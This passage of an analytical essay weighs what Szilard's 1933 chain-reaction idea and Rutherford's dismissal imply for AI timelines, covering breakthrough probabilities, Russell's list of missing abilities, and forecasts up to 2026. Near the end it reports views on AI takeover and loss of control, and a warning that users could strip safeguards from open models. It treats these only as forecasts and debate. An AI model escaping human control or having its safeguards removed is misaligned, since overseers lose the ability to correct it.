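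Neutrons can escape from the uranium, or be absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that don't split. Szilard and Fermi believed that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction until the physicist George Placzek showed them that the water absorbed too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles, with uranium and graphite purer than any made before, and started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium bred in reactors, and the United States built industrial plants to produce both.

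| Event | Date | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea | 12 September 1933, on Rhodes's date | about a day |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | over 5 years |
| Szilard and Zinn's uranium experiment | 3 March 1939 | about 5.5 years |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | about 9 years |
| First bomb test | 16 July 1945 | nearly 12 years |

Given these dates, Russell is wrong that the problem was "essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours." Szilard still needed a material that would make his idea work, and he looked for one for five years before asking to withdraw his patent. Russell's 2017 figure of five or six years is much closer to the record.

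### What the idea was worth

The phrase can reasonably be defended because Szilard had reduced a vague hope to a precise search. Earlier seekers of atomic power had no idea what would provide it, whereas he now knew that he needed a reaction that a neutron starts and that releases more neutrons. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau described the same requirement in 1934. Asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he answered that if anybody found such a reaction, "one is all set".

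The long delay was also partly bad luck. Uranium was splitting in Fermi's laboratory from 1934, but nobody recognised it. Dannen argues that Szilard's real mistake was to trust his colleagues' explanation of their results. If he had tested uranium himself, he would have been looking for the extra neutrons that fission gives off. This is speculation, but it gives some reason to doubt that the problem required five years.

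The idea of a chain reaction was not obvious even once fission was known. Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, recalled that neither he nor Meitner thought of it until a colleague in Copenhagen suggested it. He then decided that it couldn't happen, because uranium deposits still existed in the ground. But others thought of it without Szilard. John Dunning at Columbia wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a self-perpetuating neutron reaction since 1932–35. Fermi's group and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris detected the neutrons from fission at about the same time as Szilard and Zinn. Without Szilard, physicists would probably still have learned that a chain reaction was possible, at most weeks later.

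MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard's efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. Grace credits him with correctly predicting a chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and its possible importance in a war with Germany. His secret patent came 11 years before the first weapon, but it neither hid the technology nor interested the military. Grace couldn't establish which of the two he had intended.

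Szilard had more success in persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons from fission. Its publication in 1939 led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt that year, who set up an advisory committee on uranium. Grace found no sign that the committee caused the American programme to speed up later.

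## What one sudden breakthrough can show about AI

Rutherford was wrong about atomic power, even if the solution took years rather than hours. Whether his mistake should change anyone's mind about AI depends on how often such dismissals turn out to be wrong, and on how closely AI resembles the nuclear physics of 1933.

### How often confident experts are wrong

People retell the moonshine remark because Rutherford was wrong. Correct dismissals are seldom retold, so a collection of famous blunders makes experts look less reliable than they are. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts' confident dismissals are sometimes wrong, but not how often. To measure that, someone would have to record such dismissals as experts make them, including the dull ones, and check them decades later.

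The blogger Scott Alexander half-jokingly assumed a high rate when he reviewed *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex in January 2020. He began the review with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's maxim that distinguished but elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible and very probably wrong when they call it impossible. Clarke did not base the maxim on a count of cases.

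The maxim also doesn't cover dates, which the optimists got wrong. Simon and Minsky were both distinguished scientists who called human-level AI possible, but in the 1960s they expected it within a generation. Anyone who had learned only from Rutherford's mistake would have believed them. Such promises hurt the field. Russell recounts that a first AI bubble burst in the late 1960s, and that a 1973 report for the British government found no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised. A second bubble, in expert systems, later burst too, and by 1990 his AI course at Berkeley had 25 students.

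Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's secrecy, also led a more systematic search for sudden progress at the research group AI Impacts. The researchers looked for jumps in measures of technology, such as the size of ships or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and calculated how many years each jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly exceeded a century of progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. One of the ten was the development of nuclear weapons, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about seven thousand years' worth of earlier progress. But the group had chosen many of its trends because it expected to find jumps in them, so its counts can't show how often such jumps happen either. The nuclear jump also came with the bomb in 1945, twelve years after the idea.

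It is also unclear whether nuclear physics is the right reference class, or set of past cases, for judging AI. Physicists in 1933 knew what success would be, because measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy could be released. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an essay on Russell's Reith Lectures, doubts that AI has such a target. It argues that nobody has made clear what general-purpose intelligence means, and that no known mind is a set of modules that a designer can add or leave out. Steven Pinker made a similar complaint in a June 2020 debate with Russell, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentence would read the same.

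Russell replied that intelligence doesn't need to lie on a single scale. Chimpanzees don't stand much of a chance against humans, even though they have better short-term memories. He suggested starting from the board game Go, where machines already make better decisions than people, and removing the restrictions that make Go easy. Players can see the whole board, know all the rules, and choose from a couple of hundred moves in a game that lasts a couple of hundred turns. A person has about 600 muscles, can work each of them perhaps ten times a second, and makes plans that take years. A machine that kept its advantage without these restrictions would make better decisions than people in the real world. This makes the goal clear enough, but it also divides the problem into several parts, each of which may need its own idea.

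### One missing idea or several

Russell wrote in 2019 that AI needed "several major breakthroughs", and that this gave people "some breathing space". To illustrate how much, suppose that breakthroughs come at random and independently, one every five years on average. If *m* is the number expected in a given period (the number of years divided by five), the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), and the chance of getting at least four is 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6).

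| Breakthroughs needed | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 86% | 98% |
| Four | 0.006% | 14% | 57% |

If success takes four breakthroughs instead of one, it is about three thousand times less likely within a year, but the chance of it within twenty years falls by less than half. So Russell's breathing space is a good reason not to expect superintelligent AI next year, but it gives little reason to rule it out within twenty years.

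The calculation also assumes that people know how many ideas are missing, and they don't. Someone who is 90% sure that AI needs four more breakthroughs, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it needs only one, should put the chance of success within a year at about 1.8%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that only one is needed. The risk of a sudden arrival therefore depends more on how confident anyone can be that many breakthroughs are still missing than on the best guess of how many.

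The rate of breakthroughs could also change. If AI systems speed up research tenfold, the chance of four breakthroughs within a year rises from 0.006% to 14%. The ideas would still come one after another, but the result could look as abrupt as a single discovery to people outside the field.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that people would get warnings first. He compared them to the canaries that miners took underground, and his examples included self-driving cars and AI doctors. In the debate with Pinker, Russell himself didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably see early signs of trouble and then either fix the problem or restrict further development. This fits badly with his use of Szilard. Either the decisive step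 can come between breakfast and the end of a walk, in which case people can't count on an early warning, or the walk is a misleading example. Warnings are more likely if several breakthroughs are needed, but they help only if people recognise them and act.

### Preparing for a small chance

Reviewers of *Human Compatible* mostly didn't discuss the Szilard story. Even *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), written for the readers of *Physics Today*, doesn't mention it. Critics argued instead about whether a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention.

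Pinker thought the reasoning proves too much, because if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any expense. He asked whether people should take steps against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. His objection succeeds against the standard Russell set in 2014, a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people is more than infinitesimal, but the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life. The argument needs a probability large enough to matter, and we can't get one from the 1933 episode.

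Russell answered that nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed killer gerbils, and that if they were, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. In the book, he gives the same answer to a researcher who had compared superintelligent AI to black holes appearing near the Earth. If most physicists were trying to make such black holes, he says, people would ask them whether it was safe. This is a good reply because it separates AI from disasters that people can imagine but aren't trying to build, but it doesn't show that the spending will succeed. Governments have funded fusion research for about seventy years, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

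Pinker also objected that clever people were spending their time on exotic scenarios when they could be working on climate change, pandemics or nuclear war, and that exaggerated fear could do to AI what it had done to nuclear power. Dihal agreed about priorities. She accepted that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed "a few".

Alexander thought Russell's claim was too modest to be worth disputing. As he read it, Russell argued only that if technology keeps advancing, AI will eventually become smarter than people, and that maybe people should worry about this. He pointed out that both sceptics and believers wanted to have a couple of bright people start working on the problem, without panicking or banning anything.

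Even a small probability is enough to justify paying a few salaries. But in October 2025 Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until people can do it safely, and a ban would cost far more, so it needs a stronger case. He told the journalist Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that an acceptable chance of extinction would be between one in a hundred million and one in a billion. The heads of AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25%. Those figures are guesses, but they come from the people building the technology, and they support a ban far better than Rutherford's remarks do.

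### The abilities missing in 2019

Russell's claim that AI needed more breakthroughs was specific enough to check. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that even if all the leading experts worked together with unlimited resources and combined their best existing ideas, they would fail, and he listed what was missing.

Russell put language and common sense first. No system in 2019 could read everything published up to the end of 1973 and assess how the impeachment process against Richard Nixon was likely to turn out. Machines needed knowledge to read, but had to read to gain knowledge. Carnegie Mellon University's NELL project had tried to solve this problem by reading the web for eight years. It collected 120 million beliefs but was confident in only 3% of them, and its errors included listing the United States as another name for Nepal. Language models trained on vast amounts of text have since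 overcome the problem. They can read long documents, answer questions about them and use them in arguments, although they still make mistakes. Russell had suspected that no single breakthrough would be enough, and had expected hand-coded knowledge to help. He was right about the first point, but the models learned mainly through more text and computing, not hand-coded knowledge.

Next came cumulative discovery, in which scientists build new concepts on old ones. Russell's example was the detection of gravitational waves in 2015, which depended on centuries of physics. He thought AI was "a very long way" from matching the scientific community, or even an ordinary person, at this. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about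 prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems, within ten days in November 2026. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof immediately, whereas Russell's physicists had to build a detector. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with Russell's assessment.

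Russell thought the most important missing step was discovering new actions. He wanted a robot that knew only how to send current to its motors to find out for itself that standing up is useful, and then to build such actions into longer plans. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures something related. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. At the launch, people could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Playing a game on a screen is much simpler than controlling a physical body, so these scores don't show whether a robot could learn to stand up in the way Russell described.

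The last item was managing thought. AlphaGo repeated one kind of calculation millions of times, whereas a human player switches between setting goals, ruling out moves and dividing up the board. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, have made some progress in managing their thinking.

### Ideas or scale

No single day between 2019 and 2026 brought an AI breakthrough comparable to Szilard's. Much of the progress came from doing more of what researchers already knew how to do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists data showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A companion reading list, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, includes an analysis that attributes most of the recent gains to inference-scaling (letting a model compute for longer on each question).

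New ideas also contributed, not just larger models. Developers trained reasoning models by rewarding them for answers that a program could verify. Whether this counts as a conceptual breakthrough is partly a matter of taste, because reinforcement learning, or training by reward, was decades old and only the application was new. Russell can count it as one of his several breakthroughs, while someone who attributes progress to scale can call it engineering. A forecast that "several breakthroughs" must come first is therefore hard to test, because nobody agreed beforehand on what would qualify.

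Researchers still expect both scaling and breakthroughs to matter. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind distinguishes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. He lists scaling separately from "technological paradigm shifts", the only pathway that resembles what Szilard did. The other two are better coordination between AI agents and AI that improves itself.

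### Forecasts of the past two years

Forecasters have recently made the same kind of mistake about AI as Rutherford made. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

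Todd's evidence is better than the moonshine remark because he scored the forecasts of whole groups rather than picking one famous failure. But it covers test scores and revenue over a short period, and a forecaster who is too cautious about next year's test results may still be too optimistic about superintelligence. Forecasters in the 1960s expected AI to advance faster than it did.

Some experts have already revised their timelines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He adds that there are many sceptics. Croxton attributes the fear of a runaway loop to AI that speeds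 up research. This is the rising-rate case, in which many ordinary advances arrive close together without anyone needing a Szilard-like idea.

Russell has changed his timeline more slowly than these forecasters. In 2020 he was "reasonably confident" of superintelligent AI by the end of the century. Late in 2025 he told Whitworth that language models had probably plateaued because they had "used up all the high-quality text in the universe". He gave the AI bubble a 75% chance of bursting, and hoped for a decade of respite if it did. He still expected human-level AI eventually, and said the danger felt "quite a lot closer" than it had four years earlier.

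In February 2026, Russell said he had "never really bought into this scaling argument", according to Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. He thought the field was stuck on training circuits, his term for neural networks, when programs could express more and learn from less data. He also estimated the investment at fifty times that of the Manhattan Project. That is more than McCarthy's recipe calls for, so by that recipe only the scientific breakthroughs could still be missing.

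Russell's position in February closely resembled the careful version of Rutherford's remark, which concerned only the means then available. Rutherford was right about those means, and Russell may be right that scaling won't produce superintelligence. But the methods Russell thought had stalled contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later, so his doubts about them are now less convincing.

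Russell has sounded more urgent elsewhere. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his warning in November 2026 that freely downloadable models could within a year pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, because users could strip out the safeguards and make biological weapons. This forecast is about misuse and doesn't require superintelligence. In another 2026 interview, described in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell said that reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits". Gardels takes him to mean that AI has already crossed the threshold at which it will achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. In the quoted remarks, Russell is more guarded and treats the loss of control as still to come.

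Russell added that a less visible point comes earlier, when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to think that point has passed. He had made the same comparison in 2017, and it holds whether progress comes from one idea, several ideas or larger computers. But the comparison requires an estimate of how long the control problem will take to solve, which Russell doesn't give.
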